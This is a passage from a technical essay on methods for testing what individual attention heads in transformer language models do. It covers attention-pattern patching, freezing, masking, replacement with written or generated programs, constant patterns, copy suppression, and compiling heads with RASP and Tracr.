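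Another experiment separates where a head attends from the content it retrieves. In run 1, the model has reached node C and the prompt contains an arrow from C to D, so the model normally answers D. In run 2, the model has reached A and the prompt contains arrows from A to B and from C to E, so it normally answers B. Patching a head's attention pattern from run 1 into run 2 should make the head read run 2's arrow from C, and the model should answer E. Patching in the head's whole output should instead carry over D from run 1, and the model should answer D. In the node-walking models, patching the pattern of one selected head gave E in 77.8% of cases, and patching its output gave D in 80.9%.

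Wu and colleagues repeated this with Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model they had fine-tuned on sentences about people passing a letter to one another. Patching the attention patterns of 16 heads gave the equivalent of E in 182 of 256 cases and the equivalent of D in none. Patching the outputs of those heads gave the equivalent of D in 240 cases.

They also trained a map that lets Ouro follow eight transfers. Ouro answered 251 of 256 prompts correctly with the map and none without it. When they inserted only the 16 heads' patterns from the run with the map into the run without it, Ouro answered 248 correctly. As controls, they inserted the values instead of the patterns, took the patterns from an unrelated prompt or from an earlier loop, and used 16 other heads in the same layers. Ouro answered no prompts correctly in any of these.

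Pattern patching requires the two prompts to line up token by token. Wu and colleagues arranged this, but prompts from different tasks rarely line up. A pattern recorded on a sentence about Matthew and Robert has the wrong number of rows and columns for a question about coloured objects. To make it fit, an experimenter must decide which tokens correspond, which is already a hypothesis about the rule the tasks share.

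### Freezing the pattern

An experimenter can also record a model's attention patterns on a text, then run the model on the same text with those patterns held fixed and something else changed. This shows how much of the change's effect depends on altered attention patterns. Olsson and colleagues used a version called pattern-preserving ablation. They run the model once and save every attention pattern, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all the saved patterns forced into place.

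An ordinary ablation changes what later heads read and also where they read it. For one later head, with weights $A$ and values $v$ before the ablation and $A'$ and $v'$ after it, the average of the values changes by

$$\Delta z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, v'_j$$

Freezing the patterns removes the second sum. Suppose that, in the three-token example, ablating an earlier head lowers the last value from 10 to 8 and shifts the weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The output rises from 2.5 to 3.3. With the original weights frozen, it falls to 2.3 instead. The ablation therefore lowers the output by 0.2 through the values and raises it by 1.0 through the weights, but an ordinary ablation shows only the net rise of 0.8.

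If a previous-token head mainly helps an induction head find its target, it should appear unimportant under pattern-preserving ablation. The method can therefore help test whether two tasks use a head in the same way. If freezing the patterns removes most of the ablation damage in one task and hardly any in the other, the head affects later attention in the first task and supplies content in the second.

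Zou and colleagues similarly split the response of their gate heads into a part from changed attention and a part from changed values, counting the interaction between the two as part of the values. In all three models, removing the values part lowered accuracy more than removing the attention part. Replacing only the attention patterns of such heads would miss much of what they do.

### Blocking the pattern

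If a head's contribution to a task depends on one particular attention pattern, preventing that pattern should do about as much harm as removing the head. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Each prompt gave the model labelled examples and a new one to label. In one task, a sequence such as "X H X H" gets the label "Foo" because it repeats, and a random sequence gets "Bar".

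Crosbie and Shutova ranked all heads by how strongly they showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, and took the top 1% and the top 3%. They either replaced those heads' outputs with averages or masked part of their attention before the softmax. The mask stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same kind, where the kinds were labels, colons, line breaks and, in some tasks, categories of words. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy on the repetition task was:

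| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove the top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Block the pattern in the same heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Remove the top 3% | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block the pattern in the same heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Remove a random 3% from the same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |

On every task, blocking the pattern harmed InternLM more than removing the heads did. In Llama, blocking did about as much harm as removal with 1% of heads and less with 3%. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on this pattern, and the Llama results support that fairly well. The InternLM results need another explanation, because losing a head's useful contribution should do no more harm than removing the head.

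Renormalisation is a plausible explanation. A masked head's attention weights still have to sum to one, so the head may write material that it never normally writes. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, produced this effect in a small model. They trained one attention head on a task that required it to leave some tokens unchanged. For those tokens, the head learned to put 99.3% of its attention on a first token whose value was close to zero. Setting that value to exactly zero did not change the error. Masking the first token, which scaled the other 0.7% of the weight up to 100%, raised the error from 0.019 to 0.144.

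Fesser and colleagues studied small artificial tasks and image models, so InternLM's heads may have failed for some other reason. The attention weight freed by the mask could have moved to the first token, where it has little effect, and the heads would then have contributed almost nothing. Recording where the weight goes can settle this. Masking other tokens that hold the same amount of attention in the same heads would also help, since Crosbie and Shutova's random control removed whole heads and didn't test masking.

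### Clamping during training

These experiments all intervene on a model that has finished learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh et al., 2024) instead fixed parts of the computation throughout training. Singh and colleagues call this clamping and compare it to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control chosen neurons with light. For example, if a first-layer head is forced to attend to the previous token from the start of training, the model doesn't have to learn to do so. The time it still takes to form a working induction circuit then shows how much the rest of the circuit delays learning. Using small transformers, they identified three interacting subcircuits behind the sudden appearance of induction heads.

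A clamped model can adapt to the forced pattern because its value-output path and later layers are trained with the pattern in place. Good performance therefore shows that the pattern is sufficient for learning the task, but not that a model trained without the clamp uses it. Checking that requires a test on the unclamped model after training.

### When the target contains the answer

If an experimenter forces a copying head to attend to the right answer, the model will probably give that answer, even if the head would never have attended to that token by itself. Choosing one position out of ten supplies up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, which is as much as is needed to pick one of ten possible answers, and one bit is enough to choose between two names.

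Choosing the tokens by hand matters most when testing whether tasks share a head. If the experimenter picks the right token in both tasks, a head that copies can pass both tests even when no common rule would have led it to both tokens. The experiment supports the claim that the head does the same thing with the tokens it attends to, but doesn't test how it chooses them. The same limit applies when Merullo and colleagues force the attention of inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium. To test whether a head chooses tokens the same way in both tasks, code must compute the attention patterns from the text without access to the answer.

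A recorded pattern can also contain the answer. By the time Wu and colleagues recorded Ouro's patterns, the run with the map had nearly finished following the letter, so its heads may already have been attending to the right name. The controls are consistent with this, since a pattern from an unrelated prompt would direct attention to the wrong name. The 248 correct answers show that the 16 heads' routing is enough to deliver the result, but not how the model determined where those heads should attend.

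Zou and colleagues forced the head onto a wrong token, which is a useful check. If the answer follows the wrong token, the head is passing on specific content, and the forced row isn't just disturbing the model in some way that happens to help. It is also worth forcing other heads in the same layer onto the same token. If they change the answer just as much, the effect isn't specific to the chosen head.

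The experiment with nodes B, D and E better guards against giving the answer away. Neither run gives E without the patch, and the inserted attention pattern comes from a head that was reading an arrow to D. The patched answer therefore can't be copied from an answer that either run had already reached.

### When the pattern is unlike anything the head produces

Learned heads often spread their attention over many tokens, so putting all of it on one token can make a head's output much larger than usual. If a head spreads its weight evenly over $n$ tokens whose value vectors have the same length and point in unrelated directions, the average of those vectors is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as each one. Moving all of such a head's attention from 16 tokens to one therefore makes its output about four times as long. Later layers normalise the residual stream before using it, so the larger output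 scales down everything else in the stream. Those layers were not trained on such inputs and may respond in ways unrelated to the hypothesis.

In an extreme case, Fesser and colleagues left the attention pattern unchanged but gave an ordinary value to the token that the head attended to when inactive. The error rose from 0.019 to 0.500. Forcing a normally inactive head to attend to an informative token has a similar effect, because it adds a full-sized contribution where later layers normally receive almost none.

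Even a pattern that a head actually produced can disrupt the model when used in the wrong place. In one control for the node experiment, Wu and colleagues gave Ouro's 16 heads patterns from the wrong loop. The number of prompts with the original answer fell from 252 to 137 of 256, and nearly all the other prompts got answers that neither routing nor content would predict. Giving patterns to 16 neighbouring heads left 251 of the original answers unchanged. If the model fails a task under a forced pattern, the rule may be wrong, or the pattern may have disrupted the model.

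To tell these apart, an experimenter can compare the length of the forced output with the lengths the head produces on ordinary text. They can also move towards the target gradually, using the row $(1-\lambda)A + \lambda P$ and raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The head's output then moves in a straight line between its values at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. In the three-token example, going halfway towards the second token gives 3.25. If the answer begins to change while the output's length is still within its normal range, the new routing is the more likely cause. If the answer changes only when the output is far longer than any the head normally produces, the result is little evidence of what the head does in normal use.

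## Replacing the attention pattern with a written rule or a constant

A target picked by hand can contain the answer, so it doesn't test how a head selects the token it attends to. A written rule is a stricter test because the experimenter fixes one function beforehand, and that function must find the right token in every prompt of both tasks from the text alone.

### One rule on two prompts

The simple induction rule divided its weight between Paris and Rome because both cities follow the word "in". The version below uses more context. At each position, it finds the longest earlier stretch of text that matches the most recent tokens and attends to the token that came after it. If nothing matches, it attends to the first token.

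```
def rule(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    P = zeros(n, n)
    for i in range(n):
        best, targets = 0, [0]      # default: first token
        for j in range(1, i + 1):
            k = 0                   # length of the match before j
            while k < j and same(tokens[j-1-k], tokens[i-k]):
                k = k + 1
            if k > best:
                best, targets = k, [j]
            elif k == best and k > 0:
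                targets.append(j)
        for j in targets:
            P[i, j] = 1 / len(targets)
    return P
```

At the last position of two prompts from different tasks, the rule gives these weights (counting each letter and word as one token):

| Prompt | Candidate | Match before it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| K R M T K R | M | K R | 1 |
| Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in | Paris | Anna lives in | 1 |
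| (same prompt) | Rome | lives in | 0 |

The function `same` ignores a space at the start of a token. If it didn't, the rule would fail on the second prompt in GPT-2, where "Anna" at the beginning of a text and "Anna" after a space are different tokens. Both matches would stop at "lives in", and the weight would again be split between the two cities.

Suppose the second prompt ended with "The city where Anna lives is" instead. The word "is" has not occurred before, so the rule puts all its weight on the first token. A person choosing by hand would still pick Paris. If the model needs the head for this prompt and fails when the rule replaces the head's attention, the head's routing probably involves more than matching text. The experimenter can then write a better rule, but must test it on new prompts.

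The rule could also be too powerful. It compares stretches of tokens of any length, while an induction head may have access only to the token just before each position. If the model succeeds, the rule may have done work that other components normally do.

### Having a language model write the rules

Writing rules by hand for hundreds of heads would be slow, so Hayes and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write them. For each head, they followed these steps:

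1. Record the head's attention on texts from TinyStories, a dataset of short stories in simple English.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and list them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, as pairs of tokens with the weight between them.
3. Ask for a Python function that reproduces the pattern.
4. Score the function against the real attention, show the language model its best and worst examples, and ask for one revision.
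5. Keep whichever version scores better on held-out text.

This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, and cost about $150. For each head, Hayes and colleagues then tried the programs written for the same model's other heads and kept the one that fit best.

They measured fit by Intersection-over-Union (IoU), which compares the learned pattern $A$ with the program's pattern $P$ entry by entry:

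$$\text{IoU}(A, P) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, P_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, P_{ij})}$$

Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with no overlap score 0. For example, here is a program that always attends to the first token, scored on a text of three tokens with invented weights:

| Position | Learned weights | Program's weights | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
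| 2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The score is 2.3 / 3.7, or 0.62. Because every row sums to 1 in both patterns, the elementwise minima and maxima for a row add up to 2. If the two patterns share a fraction $s$ of their attention weight, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$, so an IoU of 0.70 means that they share about 82% of the weight.

IoU doesn't account for what the head copies from each position. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 0.1 on the word that the task requires. The first-token program scores 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.82, on that row, but replacing the head's attention with it removes almost everything the head contributes. Even a program with a high IoU therefore needs to be tested by inserting it and running the task.

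The best programs had a mean IoU of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B according to the main text, though an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The fit was worse for BERT, which can also attend to later tokens. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was written for a different head. Some programs are evidently general enough to fit many heads, so a good fit with one of them does little to show what distinguishes one head from another.

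### What replacement did to the models

Hayes and colleagues inserted the programs into the three models other than BERT, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU, and measured perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, so lower is better. With 25% of the heads replaced, they report an average increase in perplexity "as low as" 16%, which means the average negative log-probability rose by about 0.15 nats per token.

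That figure applies to the quarter of heads that the programs fitted best, on text from TinyStories, the dataset used to write the programs. It doesn't show what would happen after replacing a quarter of heads chosen at random, or heads chosen because a task depends on them.

They also ran the altered models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag (continuing a description of an event), PIQA (physical common sense), SciQ and ARC-Easy (school science), Social IQA (social situations) and COPA (cause and effect). They found no significant loss in accuracy with up to 30–40% of the heads replaced. This is a good test of whether the programs generalise, because programs written from simple stories had to work unchanged on science questions. However, each benchmark had only 200 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the experiment could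 easily miss a small loss.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that programs can almost completely capture the functional role of up to 30–40% of heads, but their controls support a weaker claim.

In one control, Hayes and colleagues divided the programs into six categories, such as first-token and syntactic programs, and gave each replaced head a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. With a quarter of the heads replaced, TinyLlama scored 25.5% on both SciQ and ARC-Easy, about what guessing among four answers would give. So these models can't work with just any attention pattern. The categories overlapped more than intended, which should have made the wrong programs less harmful.

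Still, this control is easy to beat. Many of the best-fitted heads attend mostly to the first token and add little. A wrong program can make such a head copy full-sized values from other tokens, which may do much more harm than removing the head. The right programs can beat the control just by avoiding this harm, even if they reproduce nothing useful.

Zero ablation is a harder control. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, setting the same heads' outputs to zero raised perplexity more than inserting programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods raised perplexity by indistinguishable amounts until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the heads with the highest IoU are largely attention sinks, which the model hardly needs. On the benchmarks, programs and zero ablation gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of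 TinyLlama's had been replaced.

For GPT-2, then, the claim about 30–40% of heads rests on benchmarks that the model would also have passed with those heads deleted. Perplexity did differ between using the programs and deleting the heads, so the programs preserve something in GPT-2 that the multiple-choice questions don't measure. The evidence that the programs are useful is strongest for Llama-3B.

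### Why this isn't a test of one shared head

Hayes and colleagues applied each head's program unchanged to every benchmark, as a test of the shared-head hypothesis requires. But they chose heads by how well programs fitted them, and did not show that any one head was necessary for two of the benchmarks.

Replacing many heads together also makes it impossible to attribute the result to any one of them. At the 25% level, 36 heads change at once in GPT-2 and 168 in Llama-3B. A program could fail completely on one benchmark while other heads compensate, or a good program could look bad because another head now gives it the wrong input.

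The effect of replacing a group of heads is a poor guide to the effect of replacing each one alone. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) gave fixed attention patterns to heads in a 144-head model halfway through training. Replacing a single head from the quarter whose attention varied least raised perplexity by 0.058% on average. Thirty-six such increases would add up to about 2%, but replacing 36 heads together raised perplexity by 5.1%, though this was measured on different text.

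An average over benchmarks, or over all the tokens in a text, can also look acceptable even if a program preserves a head's role in one task and destroys it in another. To test a shared head, an experimenter would insert the program into that head alone and compare it with ablation on each task separately. The programs of Hayes and colleagues would be a convenient source of candidate rules, provided the experimenter chose among them using text from neither task.

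### Constant patterns

A constant attention pattern ignores the words in the text. Unlike an ablated head, a head with a constant pattern still averages the value vectors of the current text, so it passes on some information about the text. If a written rule does no better than a constant on a task, that task gives no evidence for the part of the rule that depends on the words.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over a set of texts. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, models that read a whole text at once, and trained a small classifier to perform each task from the frozen model's internal states. Replacing every head lowered scores by 8% on average relative to the original, while replacing half of the heads barely lowered them and sometimes raised them.

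The results differ considerably between tasks. The table gives the scores for the smaller RoBERTa with all its heads altered. The last column is the recovery score, calculated here from the rounded results:

| Task | Learned attention | Average pattern | Zero ablation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
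| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

Finding names looks like a good task for a replacement test, because removing the heads does a lot of damage. But constant patterns repair 91% of it, so a written rule could score highly there without choosing its targets from the words. Judging whether one sentence follows from another leaves more room for a rule to prove itself. (These scores come from replacing all the heads, and an experimenter would have to repeat the comparison for a single one.)

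The score also depends on which constant is used. When the task was finding names, a pattern in which every token attends only to itself scored 0.55, slightly worse than zero ablation. A pattern that favours nearby tokens scored 0.77. The averages did better because they preserve each head's typical attention pattern. About 90% of the averages put weight on the current token or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special markers.

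The trained classifier could also have compensated for some of the damage, since it learned with the constant patterns in place and could use every layer. Performance dropped more when Hassid and colleagues had the models predict missing words, the task the models were originally trained on. The researchers attribute this to the models' specialisation in that task, because ELECTRA, which was trained on a different one, lost less. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting missing words to begin with, so its performance may have had less room to fall.

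Fixed patterns can also work in a modern generative model without further training. Li, Tai and colleagues gave constant patterns to 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, choosing the heads whose attention varied least between texts. Accuracy on five tasks changed by −1.1 to +0.3 points, with an average loss of 0.4 points. These heads were already nearly constant, so the result doesn't extend to heads whose targets depend on the text.

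### When the model trains after the replacement

As with clamping, if training continues after the replacement, the rest of the model can adapt to the new pattern, so good performance is no longer evidence of what the original head did.

Li, Tai and colleagues measured the size of this effect in a model with 124 million parameters. They gave 25% of its heads constant patterns at different points in training, let training run to its planned end, and compared the result with a model that kept ordinary attention throughout:

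| Training completed before replacement | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

They reselected the heads and recomputed the patterns at each point, so adaptation may not account for the whole difference. The 36 heads they replaced at the midpoint allow a more direct comparison, because the heads and patterns then stayed the same. Replacing them raised perplexity by 5.1% immediately, but the increase shrank to 0.67% after the remaining 2,500 training updates.

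Further training can also make deleting heads look harmless. When half of the heads were altered at the midpoint, perplexity ended 2.5% higher with constant patterns and 3.0% higher with the same heads deleted. The small increase with constant patterns therefore does not by itself show that they preserved the heads' function.

Some studies fix the patterns before training begins. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained translation models in which seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer (the part that reads the source sentence) had fixed patterns, such as attending to the previous token. The English-to-German model scored 24.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 25.0 for ordinary attention. The fixed patterns helped when there was little training data, raising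 the Vietnamese-to-English score from 26.2 to 29.2.

Raganato and colleagues then disabled one kind of head at a time in the trained models. Removing the previous-token heads lowered BLEU by about 3 points for translation between English and German, while removing the learned heads lowered it by less than 1. This is good evidence that attending to the previous token is useful for translation, but because the researchers chose that pattern themselves, it can't show that any head in an ordinary model attends this way.

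In *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing one set of rules on two tasks. They inspected the most important heads in two BERT-based models, one trained to select sentences for a summary and the other to find where a text changes topic. They found three kinds of pattern in both models: attending to other occurrences of the same token, to tokens in the same sentence or passage, and to a neighbouring token. They wrote each pattern as a condition that is true or false for any pair of tokens.

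They then trained smaller models with these rules built into half of the heads. The ROUGE-1 score for summaries, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 40.5 to 41.4, and the F1 score for topic boundaries rose from 0.67 to 0.73. The same rules helped with both tasks, but each task had its own model, and the rest of the model adapted to the rules during training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one head performs the same operation in both tasks.

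It also shows that a rule may look useless when tested alone. For summaries, adding only the same-token rule raised ROUGE-1 by 0.03 and adding only the same-sentence rule raised it by 0.05, but adding both raised it by 0.84.

A shared-head test should therefore keep every learned weight fixed. If an experimenter trains the model after replacing its attention, the ablated model needs the same amount of training, so that both have the same chance to recover.

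### Keeping only the behaviour that the hypothesis describes

An experimenter can also leave the head in place and delete everything it does that a hypothesis does not predict. If the hypothesis is right, little should change. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small.

Earlier studies had found that head 10.7 makes the right answer less likely in some tasks. McDougall and colleagues propose that the head generally suppresses copying. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

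To test this, they split the head's output into the contributions it receives from each earlier token, and applied two filters:

- The routing filter keeps the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point in its computation, considers most likely to come next. It replaces the other contributions with averages.
- The content filter keeps only the part of each contribution that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

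They compared the altered model's predictions with the original's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t) \log \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}$$

Here $\pi(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $\pi'(t)$ the altered one. If $\bar{D}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence with the filters on and $\bar{D}_{\text{ablated}}$ the average after replacing the head's direct effect on the output with its mean, the share of the effect explained is

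$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

On OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The routing filter alone preserved 95.2% and the content filter alone 81.1%. The test covers ordinary text, so choosing convenient prompts would help much less than it would in a test on one narrow task.

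The 76.9% needs context because high scores aren't unique to copy suppression. The separate filters also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, although head 10.7 scored highest on the combined test. Copy suppression explained 82% of head 10.7's net effect on the model's loss (its average negative log-probability), but only 45% when McDougall and colleagues counted the size of each change regardless of direction. The figures differ because helpful and harmful changes can cancel out in the net effect, and this head makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them.

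The routing filter is also a weaker test than a replacement. It selects which tokens the head may read from but keeps the learned attention weights on them, so it doesn't test whether the hypothesis predicts how strongly the head attends to each one. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues left the content unfiltered and recomputed the attention to each earlier token using only the direction in the residual stream that represents a prediction of that token. This preserved 25% of the effect, compared with 95.2% for the routing filter. The figure rose to 61% after they included related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted two adjustable numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

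Copy suppression also shows how one operation can look like several. Head 10.7 lowers the correct name's logit in indirect object identification, and on repeated random strings it lowers the logit of the token that should come next. Both effects make sense if the head suppresses whatever the model is about to copy. An experimenter could test whether the head does the same thing in both tasks by applying the same filters to each task separately, since an average over web text doesn't show how much of the head's effect the filters preserve in either task.

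Where head 10.7 attends depends on what the earlier layers have predicted, so its attention pattern would be hard to reproduce with a program that takes only the text as input. A replacement that reads the residual stream could use those predictions directly.

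## Compiling a replacement head into the weights

A compiled head computes its own queries and keys from the residual stream, so it can respond to changes in earlier layers, unlike a program that takes only the text as input.

Compiling the head into the weights makes a stricter test possible. Suppose an experimenter replaces a previous-token head's output with its output on another text. A learned induction head that depends on that output will then attend to a different position. A program that overwrites the attention pattern will keep attending to the same position, because the input text hasn't changed. A compiled head's attention should move, and if it moves to the same token as the learned head's, that is some evidence that both heads select tokens in the same way.

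Accuracy can miss such differences. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) compared ways of choosing which hidden units to remove from an image model. After further training, every method, including random choice, ended within 0.7 points of the original 84.6% accuracy. In other image models, swapping internal states between inputs distinguished the methods somewhat better.

### RASP and Tracr

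Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Each variable in RASP has one value per position. For example, `tokens` contains the text and `indices` contains the position numbers. Two operations move information between positions:

- `select` compares a key variable with a query variable and returns a matrix with 1 where the comparison is true and 0 elsewhere.
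- `aggregate` uses each row of that matrix to average another variable over the selected positions.

If the three rows select the first position, nothing, and the first two positions, then aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 gives 10, 0 and 15.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. Each `select` becomes a head's query and key weights, the matching `aggregate` becomes its value and output weights, and calculations at a single position become MLPs.

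A softmax can't produce an empty row, so Tracr requires a marker at the start of every text. When a row might be empty, the compiler gives the marker a score halfway between a match and a non-match. The head then attends to the marker only if nothing else matches, much as trained induction heads default to the first token.

Tracr limits which rules fit in one head, because the selected tokens always share the head's attention equally. Tracr doesn't combine conditions, but Lindner and colleagues worked out when one head could. A head can require two conditions at once by adding their scores. It generally can't accept either of two unrelated conditions, because a token that meets both would score higher and take nearly all the attention. This helps when testing a shared head, because it rules out the simplest way of joining two unrelated rules into one. However, an earlier MLP could still combine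 the conditions into a new variable for the head to read.

### A previous-token head and an induction head

The program below describes both heads, assuming each position can see only itself and earlier positions:

```
before   = select(indices, indices, lambda k, q: k == q - 1)
previous = aggregate(before, tokens)
match    = select(previous, tokens, lambda k, q: k == q)
guess    = aggregate(match, tokens)
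```

To build the previous-token head from the first two lines, represent position $i$ by a one-hot vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Choose $W_Q$ to copy this vector and multiply it by $b\sqrt{d}$, which cancels the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$. Choose $W_K$ to shift the vector by one place, so that position $j$ has the key $e_{j+1}$. The scores are then

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = b\, e_i \cdot e_{j+1} = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

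With $n$ visible tokens, the softmax gives the previous token a weight of

$$\frac{e^b}{e^b + n - 1}$$

| Score $b$ | 10 visible tokens | 1,000 visible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.957 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

A score that works on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones. Unless configured otherwise, Tracr multiplies its scores by 100, which makes the leakage negligible. A default token also requires a higher score. If the marker scores $b/2$ and none of the other nine tokens matches, the marker gets 0.94 of the weight at $b = 10$ and 0.9996 at $b = 20$.

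The value and output weights copy the token at the attended position into the dimensions for `previous`. The induction head uses the current token as its query and `previous` as its key. On the string K R M T K, the residual stream contains:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | K | R | M | T | K |
| `previous` | marker | K | R | M | T |

The query at position 5 is K. Only position 2 has K as its previous token, so the head attends there and copies R into `guess`. If K had occurred twice before, followed by different tokens, the head would average those two tokens. Tracr doesn't support averaging for variables such as `tokens`, because an average of two tokens isn't a token.

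Models can also learn programs of this kind. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers under constraints that let software convert the trained models into Python. In the basic version, each head reads one key variable, one query variable and one value variable, attends to a single position, and writes to its own dimensions. If several positions match, the head attends to the closest.

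On a small in-context learning task, one such model learned the same two steps. Its first head copies the preceding token, and its second uses that copy to find the number that followed an earlier occurrence of the same letter. But the first head's rule isn't fully general, since the Python code has it attend one position back from positions 1 to 7 but to position 0 from position 9. The task may never have needed the preceding token there. The conversion works only for models trained under these constraints, so it can't extract a program from a head in GPT-2.

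### Putting the head into a trained model

Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting Tracr to compile only part of a model, which could then replace part of a trained one. They cite Nanda and colleagues, who replaced components of a small modular-addition transformer with idealised versions and found that performance could improve. This is much harder in a language model, because nobody has labelled the dimensions of its residual stream.

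The compiled head needs to read variables such as position or the previous token. An experimenter can estimate where each variable is represented by fitting a linear map to it from the residual stream at the head's input, and then build $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from that map. Any error in the map causes errors in the attention scores. Raising $b$ doesn't necessarily help, because it multiplies these errors too.

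The one-hot construction also needs too many dimensions. Queries and keys in GPT-2 have 64 dimensions per head, while the model has 1,024 positions and about 50,000 possible tokens. The rotation described earlier solves this for positions. Each token could get a random 64-dimensional vector of length 1. Identical tokens would score $b$, while different tokens would typically score within about $b/8$ of zero. With one match among 1,000 other tokens, the match would get about 0.91 of the attention weight at $b = 10$ and more than 0.999 at $b = 20$. These weights assume that the map recovers every token perfectly.

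Normalisation is a further problem, which Tracr avoids by leaving out the normalisation layers. In a trained model, normalisation rescales each variable before the head reads it, by an amount that depends on everything else in the residual stream, so the effective value of $b$ varies between positions.

The compiled head must also write its output in the directions that later layers learned to read from the original head. If it wrote the right token in new directions, it would have little useful effect. Keeping the learned $W_V$ and $W_O$ preserves the original directions, so the experiment tests only routing.

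The experimenter could compile the whole head by fitting the new output weights to the original head's outputs on text from neither task. If the model can still do both tasks, the written operation is enough to replace the entire head. If it can no longer do one of them, the cause could be the rule, the estimated variables, the copied content or the output directions.

Program replacement is therefore a sensible first step when the rule can be computed from text. If the program preserves performance on both tasks but a compiled head with the learned value-output path doesn't, the compiled head must be producing a different attention pattern. In that case the rule is adequate, and the fault is probably in how the head reads its variables. The experimenter should fix that before compiling the value-output path.

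Fitting can also make the test too easy. If an experimenter adjusts all of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ until the new head reproduces the old head's attention, the result is a second learned head, which doesn't test any written rule. The experimenter should choose the variables in advance and fit the maps only to those variables, without using the original head's attention or the model's performance on either task.

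### Compiled parts in pretrained models

Compiled components can run inside a pretrained language model without disturbing it much. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story generator into 40 layers and placed them before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. When a user asks for a story, Qwen writes the first sentence and the compiled layers continue it one character at a time.

The compiled layers had to reproduce the generator's arithmetic exactly, although Qwen's number format can't represent every integer above 256. Chawla and Dhiman trained the generator with units that output 1 if a sum $z$ of integers reaches a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Two ordinary MLP units can compute this exactly, provided the numbers stay small:

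$$[z \ge \theta] = \max(0,\, z - \theta + 1) - \max(0,\, z - \theta)$$

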